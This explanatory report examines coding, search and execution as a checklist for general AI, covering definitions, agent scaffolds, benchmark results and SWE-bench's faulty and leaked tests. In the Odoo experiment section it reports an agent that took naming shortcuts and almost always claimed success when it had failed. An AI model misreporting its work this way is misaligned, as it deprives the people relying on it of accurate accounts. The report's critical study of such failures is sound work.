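# Coding, search and execution as a checklist for general AI

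## What the checklist claims and where it came from

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. People disagree about how to tell when one exists, so some researchers and companies track progress with a short checklist of abilities, each with a test and a pass mark. One such checklist covers coding, search and execution. The rationale is that a system that can write programs, find information and act inside software can attempt most of the work people do at a computer, so progress in those abilities roughly indicates progress toward general AI.

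Buying mobile phone plans for sixty staff can involve search, coding and execution. An office manager first finds out which suppliers serve the area, what they charge, and what their contracts say about roaming and early exit. This is search, which means finding, checking and combining information that she did not start with. She then codes by writing, running and debugging a short script that uses last year's usage file to work out what each plan would have cost the firm. Finally, she logs in to the chosen supplier's website, uploads the staff list and places the order. This is execution, which means acting in an environment to change its state, in this case by giving the firm a new contract.

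A couple of steps could fit more than one category. Running the script does something on a computer, but it counts as coding because the program is her own. Clicking around the supplier's site counts as search while she is only reading, and as execution once she submits something. The parts also rarely stay in order. If the checkout page shows a set-up fee that the price list left out, she has to go back, find out whether the rivals charge one too, and rerun the script. Using several abilities in one task, and choosing when to use each, is called composition. An AI system could be good at all three parts of this job but bad at composition.

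### Models, agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

In this report, a model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to its input. On its own, it can draft the phone order but not place it. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking actions in a loop and reading their results. *Language Agents*, Yao's Princeton dissertation (2024), describes each round of the loop. Software turns the state of the environment into text, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text for the next round.

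The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. Many sources call it a "harness". In the usual split, as untest3d (2026) summarises it in *Ethan Mollick's guide to AI in the agentic era*, models are the brains, apps are the interfaces, and harnesses give the AI its tools. A scaffold can be small. Graham Neubig is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief scientist of the company behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In a talk published as Latent Space's *2024 in Agents* (2024), he counted five or six tools in OpenHands: two for running programs, two for editing files, and one for web browsing. He admitted that counting web browsing as one tool was cheating a bit, since it includes scrolling, clicking and typing.

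A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Yao's WebShop, an early benchmark for agents, is a simulated online shop. The agent receives a shopping instruction, types a query, picks a product and its options, buys it, and gets a score between 0 and 1.

Any such score measures the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 35.3% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 questions about editing realistic spreadsheets, and 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet files directly. People scored 71.3%. These 2025 results are a poor guide to current systems, but a single change in access raised the score by about ten points, so a pass mark that does not specify the scaffold is incomplete.

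### Which general AI?

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Beebom's *ChatGPT’s New ‘Deep Research’ AI Agent Brings OpenAI Closer to AGI* quotes this definition alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested that the company's new research agent could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world". Beebom's writer took this as a hint that AGI was close. But a single-digit percentage is far below "most", and the definition requires a system to outperform humans at the work, not just do it.

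The checklist only partly fits the Charter. "Outperform" means the pass marks would have to be above human level. "Economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing, which an agent cannot do through a browser. A completed checklist could at best cover the paid work that people do at a computer. Testing agents cannot establish whether that is most of the economy's valuable work, which is a question about labour markets.

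Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines general AI as a system that can do any cognitive task that humans can do. By that definition, the checklist can only rule systems out. A system that cannot code at human level is not general AI. One that can code, search and execute might be, but it could still fail at other cognitive tasks.

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, proposed a narrower definition of AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a ...". He explicitly leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, since using a computer is only part of them. The checklist fits this definition best because its abilities are the ones that let an agent operate a computer.

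Even so, the fit is less close than it looks. Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, before its public launch and judged it "almost" AGI. From one prompt, the model turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this, but the model studied the source code of two apps made for the device, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and produced six games. The task took both search and coding, and the model did both well.

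Most of the trouble in his other trials came from poor taste, poor judgement or not knowing when to stop, which the checklist does not cover under coding, search or execution. He asked for a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and got an accurate but joyless website with tests. He asked for original research, and got a clever study that ran to 182 pages because the model answered every critique with another analysis and never cut anything. One failure does belong on the checklist. He had told the model to preregister its hypothesis and methods, which means lodging them publicly before seeing results, but it never posted them outside the project. These are one person's trials without a scoring rule, so they cannot show how common such failures are. They suggest, though, that a system could do very well on the checklist and still not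 meet the definition that suits the checklist best.

Mollick calls this condition "Jagged AGI". In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he had already applied the term in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, while admitting that he did not know whether they were AGI. A label that covers models nineteen months apart cannot measure the difference between them. A checklist's main advantage is probably that its author has to write down the pass marks before the results come in.

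### Three claims

People who cite the checklist may be making any of three claims. The sufficiency claim is that coding, search and execution are together enough to attempt most computer work. The milestone claim is that reaching human level in each ability marks a stage on the way to general AI. The evidence claim is that if a system passes the tests, we should be more confident that general AI is near or here.

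The first can be true without the last, as an example shows. Suppose an accounts department hires a temp and gives him a laptop and the right logins. Everything the department does goes through a browser, a spreadsheet or a payment system, so if he can search, code and execute, he can at least attempt any task there. Now suppose a company announces that its agent has passed a test of each ability, but the developers spent months training it on tasks built just like the test tasks. How much should the announcement change anyone's mind?

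The answer depends on a ratio: the chance that a general system would pass, divided by the chance that a narrow, well-drilled system would pass. Multiply the prior odds by that ratio and the result is the new odds. Say an observer starts out 20% confident that the agent is general (odds of 1 to 4), and that a general agent would pass 95% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is not:

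- If a drilled narrow agent would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, and the observer's confidence rises from 20% to about 70%.
- If a drilled narrow agent would pass 80% of the time, the ratio is about 1.2, and confidence rises from 20% to about 23%.

The list of abilities is the same in both cases. Someone who thinks the second case describes today's tests can fully accept the sufficiency claim and still give little weight to a completed checklist.

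The milestone claim is about the ability itself, while the evidence claim is about a test of it. The evidence claim therefore depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The milestone claim can be true even if the tests are poor or the sufficiency claim is false. For example, any general AI might have to reach human-level coding first, even if coding, search and execution leave out half of what an office needs.

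### Where the idea came from

The checklist of coding, search and execution seems to have no single author. The closest statements date from May 2024 to August 2025, and none matches it exactly.

The checklist's focus on digital environments comes from Yao's dissertation, which argued that researchers had been testing agents in the wrong places. Agents that deal with people or the physical world are practical, but experiments with them are slow and expensive. Game-playing agents are cheap to test, but what they learn rarely transfers. Yao argued that real digital environments such as the internet offered both scale and practical value, and he called work in them "digital automation". Of two benchmarks for this work, WebShop tested searching and buying, and InterCode tested coding by having agents run their code, read the output and try again.

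The idea of testing agents on real computer work came partly from an experiment showing that an agent can do well on a language task without understanding any language. Yao and his colleagues took an agent that had learned to play text adventure games by trial and error, and replaced every description and command with a meaningless string of characters. If the agent had been reading, its score should have fallen sharply. Instead, its score across 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. The agent had been memorising the games, using the words only as markers.

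Yao's stated goal was general-purpose autonomous agents. His plans for future work include two things on the checklist, automated coding and an agent that reads the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. They also go beyond the checklist to include curiosity, long-term memory, and the ability to infer what people want and collaborate with them.

Neubig's talk at a NeurIPS conference side event in December 2024 is the closest thing to the sufficiency claim. He described a very capable person sitting down with a browser, a terminal and an editor for text and code, and asked, "What could you do with that?" The first answer in the transcript is "Everything", which he softened to "Probably a lot of things". He added that such tools covered about 99% of his own working day.

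The thought experiment makes a convincing case that a browser, a terminal and an editor are enough tools for someone who already has general intelligence, at least for the work of a computer science professor, whose working day is not typical. It doesn't show that a system that can operate these tools has general intelligence, because it starts with a human who is already highly competent.

Neubig's team gave several models the same scaffold and tools. Anthropic's Claude came out far ahead, while GPT-4o tended to keep repeating a failed action. Besides tool use and coding, Neubig wanted a model to follow instructions well, understand its environment, and notice and recover from its own errors. A defender of the checklist could reasonably count these abilities as part of coding or execution, but then the tests have to be hard enough to require them.

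The talk also shows why coding tends to cover other skills on such lists. Neubig's example was a task that is mostly search, finding which of four countries is the cheapest place to buy a smartphone. An agent that calls a separate tool for every exchange rate, price and tax needs about 30 calls. OpenHands instead lets the model do the search by writing one program that calls all the tools at once.

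The clearest early statement of the milestone claim is in the GLM-4.5 Team's *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. *GLM-4.5* describes the ambition behind AGI as human-level cognitive ability across diverse domains, and names agentic ability, reasoning and coding as "the measure of a truly generalist model". Coding appears in both this list and the coding, search and execution checklist. Agentic ability, meaning interaction with external tools and the real world, covers both execution and search. Reasoning is not a separate item on the checklist, but is treated as something the other abilities require.

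When search is counted as part of agentic ability, an average score can hide large differences between tasks. In the team's own results, GLM-4.5 scored 70.1% on TAU-Bench, which tests tool use in simulated customer service, but 26.4% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. The team also chose its yardstick in the same document that launched the model, and it asserts that these three capabilities measure a generalist without offering an experiment to show it.

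### How OpenAI's separate agents became one product

While researchers were writing checklists for general AI, OpenAI was selling the listed abilities as separate products. Operator used websites, deep research found and combined sources, and Codex wrote software. OpenAI did connect deep research to AGI when it launched the product in February 2025. It argued that a system must be able to synthesise knowledge before it can create any, and said it had long pictured AGI as capable of novel scientific research. This claim covers only search, which it treats as a necessary milestone, and leaves open how much else AGI would need.

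In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent and added a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, lists multi-step research, a remote browser for carrying out tasks, and a terminal for running code, which closely matches the checklist of coding, search and execution. The launch post never mentions AGI and gives practical reasons for the merger. Operator could not do deep analysis or write detailed reports, while deep research could not interact with a website to refine its results or reach pages behind a login. Many of the requests people typed into Operator were also better suited to deep research. The merged agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, 17.4 points above deep research, but it also ran on a new model, so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra tools alone.

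The second round of merging started from coding. In March 2026 MacRumors (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI would extend Codex to office tasks beyond coding, then add ChatGPT and its Atlas browser. By June, according to Goria (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, a sixfold rise since its launch. The combined desktop app arrived in July with a built-in browser and a new general-purpose agent, ChatGPT Work. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reported that OpenAI would discontinue Atlas. Anzar, in *How ChatGPT Work agent lays foundation for OpenAI's AI super app ambition*, describes three modes: Chat for everyday help, Work for complex tasks with many steps, and Codex for developers.

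Commercial pressure could explain this history as well as a plan to tick off the list could, since Anthropic was doing well with its rival products Claude Code and Cowork, and customers prefer one window to three. The mergers do support the observation that real jobs mix the abilities, and that users do not sort their jobs by ability before handing them over. In 2025 people were bringing research questions to Operator. In November 2026 TecStudio's *OpenAI une abas Chat e Work do ChatGPT no desktop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was merging the Chat and Work tabs as well, because users found the division confusing.

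## Choosing which abilities go on the list

OpenAI sold coding, search and execution together because its customers wanted them together. A checklist for general AI needs a better reason to include them, and the usual one is that office work happens in software. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, write that knowledge work "takes place entirely in software", by which they mean business apps, browsers, spreadsheets and databases. "Entirely" is too strong, since office work also includes meetings. Still, most office tasks end with a change to a file or a record, and an agent that can access the file can at least try the task.

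### What each ability is for

Most agents can use only the tools that a developer wrote for them in advance. Ivanov and colleagues imagine a banking agent with four tools: read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer. That agent can't tell a customer how much she spends on taxis, but an agent that can code can write a fifth tool to find out. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. When a standard chemistry package would not load, the model installed Java, downloaded a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, and ran the names through it.

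Search gives a model information that even a very large training set cannot include, such as this morning's prices or the contract in a company's shared folder.

Execution is for systems that have no programming interface, meaning no way for another program to send them commands. A supplier's website or an old payroll program may offer only a screen, so the agent has to look, click and type as a clerk would. Without this ability, an agent could work out the best phone plan for sixty staff but be unable to order it.

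The abilities overlap, mostly because coding can substitute for the other two. An agent can write a program that queries a search engine, or one that places an order if the supplier has a programming interface. This is a good reason to weight coding heavily. It also means that passes in all three abilities may not be independent evidence, since strong coding skill could produce most of them.

### What a computer can do and what an agent does reliably

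A quicker argument for the checklist shows only that an agent can attempt any computer task, while an employer needs the work finished nearly every time. The argument is that a programmable computer with enough memory and time can run any program that anyone can write, and an agent with a terminal can write and run programs, so no computer task is beyond it. By much the same reasoning, no computer task was beyond a teenager with a home computer in 1985, in principle, or would be beyond an agent that typed at random.

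Small error rates add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job correctly 36% of the time, if errors are independent and it never repairs one. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Real agents can do better because they do repair errors, but only when they notice that something has gone wrong.

An experiment by Ivanov and colleagues gives some idea of which errors agents miss. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that keeps a firm's sales, stock, manufacturing and staff records in one system. The agent got a command line, the database login and rough examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual. In a typical task, one customer wanted 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for $12,000 and another wanted 30 within ten days for $9,000. The agent had to fill both orders, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise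 procurement costs and leave list prices unchanged. A program then compared the database with the correct end state.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios but did far worse on tasks that required five or more decisions under five or more constraints. As the tasks got harder, the agent first found plans that worked but cost too much, and on the hardest tasks it also broke the constraints. Some of those tasks were hard for people to solve without a computer, so the failures do not show that the agent is below human level.

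The agent's failures are more informative than its scores. When told to buy only from American vendors, it wrote code that picked vendors with words like "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names, although each record had a country field. When told to scrap some water-damaged circuit boards, it assumed they were in a fridge, found no such location and concluded that the boards were already gone. It almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues blame the feedback from Odoo, which returns an error if a command is malformed but accepts an order that breaks company policy.

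People at a single company, Agentic Labs, tested 2025 models on 20 scenarios, and current models may do much better. The explanation should still apply even if scores improve, because as long as business software doesn't flag bad decisions, a model that is better at coding can still make them without detecting them.

### A test of a short list

Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), from Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon, came closest to testing the checklist experimentally. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, they asked what minimal set of general tools would let one agent do well on diverse tasks. The best published agents at the time were specialists. Those that repaired software usually could not browse the web, and several strong web agents could not write code.

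Soni and colleagues argued that an agent could tackle most tasks with three capabilities: coding, multimodal web browsing and information access. Multimodal web browsing means reading a page as both text and image, then clicking or typing on it. Information access covers searching the web and reading files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. These capabilities nearly match the checklist of coding, search and execution, except that browsing combines execution with some search.

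They called their agent OpenHands-Versa, and built it as follows:

- **Coding** came ready-made from OpenHands.
- **Browsing** in OpenHands had relied on a text outline of each page. The team added a screenshot with a labelled box around every button, link and text field, so that the model could name what it wanted to click. To save space, the agent kept only the latest page and replaced each earlier one with a placeholder.
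- **Information access** needed a search service designed for programs, because websites kept stopping the agent's browser with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The team also added a converter that turns slides, PDFs and other files into simply formatted text.

A fixed prompt also told the agent, every ten steps, to summarise its progress and plan the rest.

The team tested the same agent on three benchmarks. In GAIA, the agent answers research questions that require searching the web and reading files. In SWE-Bench Multimodal, it repairs software that people see on screen, such as charts and web pages. In The Agent Company, it does jobs at a simulated software firm, and the scores below count only jobs completed in full.

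| Benchmark | OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4 | Best earlier published result | Same model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet): OpenHands-Versa / plain OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.16% | 49.83% | 51.16% / 37.21% |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 34.43% | 25.34% | 31.33% / 31.72% |
| The Agent Company | 33.14% | 24.00% | 30.86% / 26.29% |

The 2025 paper gives two different gains on The Agent Company, 9.1 points in the abstract and 6.9 in the results. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026) report the scores behind both in the conference version, which has the same title. The agent beat the best earlier published result, 24.00%, by 9.1 points, and the team's own run of a newer version of OpenHands, 26.29%, by 6.85. In both comparisons, the model differed as well as the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both agents, the gain is 4.57 points, or eight more tasks out of 175, which is the best estimate of what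 the extra tools contributed.

The other gains need to be read with the same care. On GAIA, the lead over the best earlier agent is four questions out of 301, from single runs. On SWE-Bench Multimodal, most of the 9.1-point lead over the best earlier agent came from using a newer model, since the lead shrinks to 2.3 points when both agents use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The solid result is a gain of about 14 points over plain OpenHands on GAIA, with the same model and almost no loss in software repair. OWL, a team of cooperating agents designed for GAIA-style questions, scored 58.18% on GAIA's practice set but completed only 4% of the tasks in The Agent Company.

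So one agent with a few general tools can match or beat specialists in these three areas, but Soni and colleagues concede that they have not proved the toolset is minimal. They removed their additions one at a time on GAIA's practice set, where the complete agent scored 64.24%. It scored 46.67% without the search service, 51.52% without the file converter, and 58.18% without the browser improvements. They never removed coding, and they did not repeat these tests on the other two benchmarks. Even changing the search supplier moved the score by about seven points.

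The experiment also could not easily have revealed a missing fourth ability, because the benchmarks mostly tested the abilities that the tools provided. They included no desktop programs or database administration, and the agent largely couldn't handle video. The failures are a better guide to what belongs on the list. On GAIA's practice set, half of the errors came from a wrong approach to the task, such as a false assumption or faulty reasoning, while 26.8% came from not finding the right information. In a sample of Agent Company tasks that went badly, 58.5% of the errors were loops in the browser and only 9.2% were buggy code.

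### Does coding help with other work?

Coding might also deserve its place because it makes a system better at things other than software. Two experiments from 2024 started this line of argument, and Ivanov and colleagues cite both. Wang and colleagues built CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing short Python programs instead of filling in a fixed form for each tool. On tasks that were not about coding, its success rate was up to 20% higher than that of agents using the older formats. Aryabumi and colleagues added code to the text a model first learns from, which improved its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, so a score of 50 would become about 54.

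More recently, Cheng and colleagues tested whether access to a computer helps models with tasks other than programming. They gave seven models questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction-following, first without tools and then with a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a command line and internet access. Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on instruction-following rose from 59.3% to 72.0%, and one example suggests why. The model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common, which is hard to do without tools but easy to check with a few lines of Python.

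Strong models sometimes did worse with the sandbox, although Cheng and colleagues describe their gains as consistent. GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2, another capable model, lost 11.7 points on following instructions. The smallest model lost 13.5 points in mathematics, so access to a computer can hurt a model that uses it badly. The sandbox was online, so the gains reflect search as well as coding. In a follow-up, the team trained models in the sandbox on general reading tasks, with the texts stored in files. After this training, weaker models did better with the sandbox than without it, and they improved even when working without it.

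Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hybrid-Gym* that skills transfer widely within coding. Training a model on artificial exercises, such as finding the right function in a large program, raised its score by 25.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and by 7.9 and 5.1 points on two other software benchmarks. This supports treating coding as one ability on a checklist, but it is not evidence about whether a good coder will handle a procurement policy sensibly.

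The evidence of transfer is strongest for tasks where a program can calculate or check the answer. These include a lot of office work, but far from all of it.

### Rival lists

Other lists differ. The GLM-4.5 team's has three parts, and CocoaBench, a benchmark for tasks that mix abilities, uses vision, search and coding. In *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, Shashwat Goel (posting as shash42, 2025) starts from a generally intelligent agent and works backwards to the capabilities still needed. His list includes coping with long inputs, which he links to memory, and carrying out long chains of actions. He left learning new skills from few experiences for a planned second part on capabilities that might take longer.

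Two longer lists come from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The paper takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. These scores date from October 2025 and are too old to describe current models.

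The other is Google DeepMind's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others.

| List | Items | Main difference from coding, search and execution |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5* | Agentic ability, reasoning, coding | Reasoning is separate; search and execution share an item |
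| CocoaBench | Vision, search, coding | Vision takes the place of execution |
| Soni and colleagues | Coding, multimodal browsing, information access | Includes reading images and many file types |
| shash42 | Reasoning, information seeking, tool use, long-horizon input and output, multi-agent systems | Adds memory, long tasks and work with other agents |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, speed | No separate item for any of the three |
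| Burnell and colleagues | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving, social cognition | Code generation and computer control are both parts of "generation" |

The shorter lists mostly name kinds of work, while the psychological ones name mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues define generation as the ability to produce an output, separate from the ability to decide which output to produce. Their "code generation" therefore means only writing code with the correct structure and syntax. Writing a program that solves somebody's problem would also draw on reasoning, planning, memory and several other abilities. If a system does poorly on a test of coding as work, the tester can't tell from the score which of these abilities it lacks.

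The two approaches differ most clearly on search. A list of kinds of work counts looking up the date of a battle as an ability. Burnell and colleagues describe it as a problem for testers, because a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system can look up the events online.

A manager deciding what to delegate should prefer a list of kinds of work to a list of mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues agree that cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system on the job, and they say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their score does not directly predict automation. There are also fewer good tests for mental abilities than for kinds of work. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced DeepMind's taxonomy, named half of the faculties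 on the list as having the largest gaps in testing (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and offered $200,000 in prizes for help filling them.

Listing mental abilities has an advantage for estimating how far off general AI is, because it helps to identify what is missing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* takes the weak areas in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles and asks how big an advance each one needs: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. That question is hard to answer from a score such as 33% for "execution".

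A sensible compromise is to set pass marks for kinds of work and use a list of mental abilities to look for gaps. The checklist could also borrow DeepMind's testing rules, which include private test questions, independent checks, and a human comparison group with the same tools and instructions as the AI.

### What the three leave out

An omission matters only if a system could pass good tests of coding, search and execution without the missing ability. The checklist omits physical work, for example, but this does no harm as long as nobody uses a completed checklist to claim that a system can do physical jobs such as plumbing. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, while Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot as part of generation.

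Planning probably doesn't need its own line, because an agent that cannot plan will fail any sufficiently long execution test. But the list-maker has to set long tests and record how much of the planning came from the scaffold. For example, OpenHands-Versa got a reminder to plan every ten steps, and Soni and colleagues say they have not extensively studied how well this would work on longer and more complex jobs.

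Dealing with people has a stronger case for inclusion. The Agent Company includes simulated colleagues who answer chat messages, and only 7.7% of the errors that Soni and colleagues found there were social, such as messaging the wrong person or ignoring instructions. That low share is weak evidence of social skill, because in most failures the agent was stuck in the browser, where it had little chance to make social errors. Execution covers sending a message to the finance director, but not knowing that she should hear bad news before her team does. If the checklist is meant to cover jobs that need this kind of judgment, it needs a separate test with real people.

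Judgement is a more serious gap because it affects nearly all office work. The agent that bought from vendors with American-sounding names could code and operate the business system, but it didn't check whether its shortcut matched the instruction before declaring success. DeepMind's taxonomy covers this kind of self-monitoring under metacognition. A checklist could test it by asking the agent, before grading, how confident it is that it succeeded, and by including tasks where it should stop and ask.

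The remaining abilities, memory and learning on the job, are the ones critics emphasize most. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI without long-term memory to a person with amnesia, who has to learn the context again at every meeting. They say that even a system that scored 90% overall would be badly impaired if it scored zero on storing memories. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that AI companies train models in advance to use particular programs, such as a web browser or Excel, while people don't rehearse every program they might ever need. It argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves at work, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

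The dilemma is too simple, since advance training could still be worthwhile in the meantime, and models might learn some things on the job and not others. But it does show how an agent could pass an execution test without the ability that matters. An agent that has rehearsed the fifty most common office programs may score very well and then be unable to use the fifty-first. The obvious precaution is to test it on software it has never seen. Ivanov and colleagues came close to this by withholding full documentation, and their agent navigated the software well enough to do the easy tasks.

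Defenders of the checklist reply that the scaffold can supply memory, since an agent can keep notes in a file and read them later. There is some evidence for this. When Cheng and colleagues put long documents in files instead of in the prompt, six of the seven models scored slightly higher and the seventh lost less than a point. Token use, the amount of text the model has to process, fell by as much as a factor of eight.

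Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", where strength in one area hides weakness in another. They object to using search in place of reliable recall, and to using very long prompts in place of memory, which they consider inefficient and unworkable for tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator.

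DeepMind's approach is more useful for a checklist of computer work. An employer does not care whether an agent stores the house style in its model or in a text file, as long as the next report follows it. Many of the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI*, such as recalling a grocery list or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, would be easy for an agent that can take notes. Since the framework defines its abilities through tasks, it is hard to see why an agent that passed all the memory tests by using notes should score zero on memory.

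The notebook still has limits. Documents that someone else has written and filed are easier to use than an agent's own experience, which arrives unsorted, so the agent has to guess what will matter later. When Soni and colleagues switched OpenHands-Versa to GPT-5, its GAIA score rose to 67.11%, but it completed only 26.29% of The Agent Company, 6.85 points less than with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the agent was losing its interim findings. The scaffold deleted old web pages and dropped the model's reasoning after each step, and GPT-5 often recorded its findings only in that reasoning. The agent would then repeat the same subtask until it ran out of steps. The Claude models often wrote their findings in text that the scaffold kept.

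A checklist with only coding, search and execution would record a memory failure as weak execution. A better scaffold might fix the failure, which supports the checklist's defenders, but someone must first identify memory as the cause. Some skills may also be impossible to write down. An experienced bookkeeper spots a suspicious invoice partly because she has seen thousands of ordinary ones, and she might struggle to explain how in a note. A direct test of whether an agent learns from experience would give it the same job every day for a month, let it keep whatever notes it liked, and compare its mistakes in the last week with those in the first.

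## Testing the coding ability

Coding is the easiest of the three abilities to test, because a scoring program can run the agent's code and check what it does. Deciding how much coding ability should count as a pass is harder. The office manager comparing phone plans needed one short script, and an agent that reliably writes scripts like that may be good enough for the sufficiency claim. The milestone claim requires human-level coding, which presumably means the level of professional programmers.

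Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGI*, compare coding benchmarks by rough size. Three of their entries show how far apart the possible pass marks are:

| What the agent writes | Lines of code | Time for a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short function | About 10 | Minutes | HumanEval |
| A repair to an existing program | 10 to 1,000 | Hours to days | SWE-bench |
| A whole program from a specification | 1,000 to 10,000 | Weeks to months | SWE-AGI |

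Success on coding tasks of one size is weak evidence that an agent will succeed on larger ones. To repair a program, an agent has to read a lot of unfamiliar code to find the few lines to change, and to build one, it needs a design that still works after several thousand lines have been written.

### One SWE-bench task, step by step

SWE-bench dates from 2023, and for about two years its scores were the usual evidence that a model could code. Each task starts from a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites:

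1. The agent reads the issue, which is a user's report of the problem. This one complains that Django's login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". In other words, the software looks for a user even when nobody has given a name.
2. The agent also gets a snapshot of the repository (the project's complete set of files) from just before the fix.
3. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to those files. The human programmer's patch added two lines that make the function stop if the username or password is missing.
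4. A scoring program applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. Others pass on the old code and should go on passing. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests that already passed are used to check that a fix doesn't break something else. For example, some websites have people log in with something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django's function checks for that near the start. The human programmer put the two new lines after this check. An agent that put them before it would fix the reported problem but stop those people from logging in.

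### From 2% to withdrawal

Claude 2 had the best score in the first published results, in October 2023, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, since the issue could leave out something that the hidden tests required. OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-4o at 33.2% on the new set. The increase from 2% to 33% therefore reflects both a better system and a test with fewer flawed problems.

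By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were limiting the score, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails. Other tests checked for features that the issue didn't request. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

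The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones o3 had trouble with and so were more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

Developers have since reported scores well above that. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led a public leaderboard with 95.0%, though 99 of the 100 entries were the developers' own figures (Digital Applied, 2026). A model with that score fails 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses, because a faulty test isn't always impossible to pass, but a model that had seen the answers would also do well on these problems. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

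### How answers leak

SWE-bench problems and their fixes are both public, so a model may have read the fixes in training. OpenAI first noticed this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

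OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every problem in the set, over 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it didn't reveal them. All three models could recall some of the fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one from the task's ID alone.

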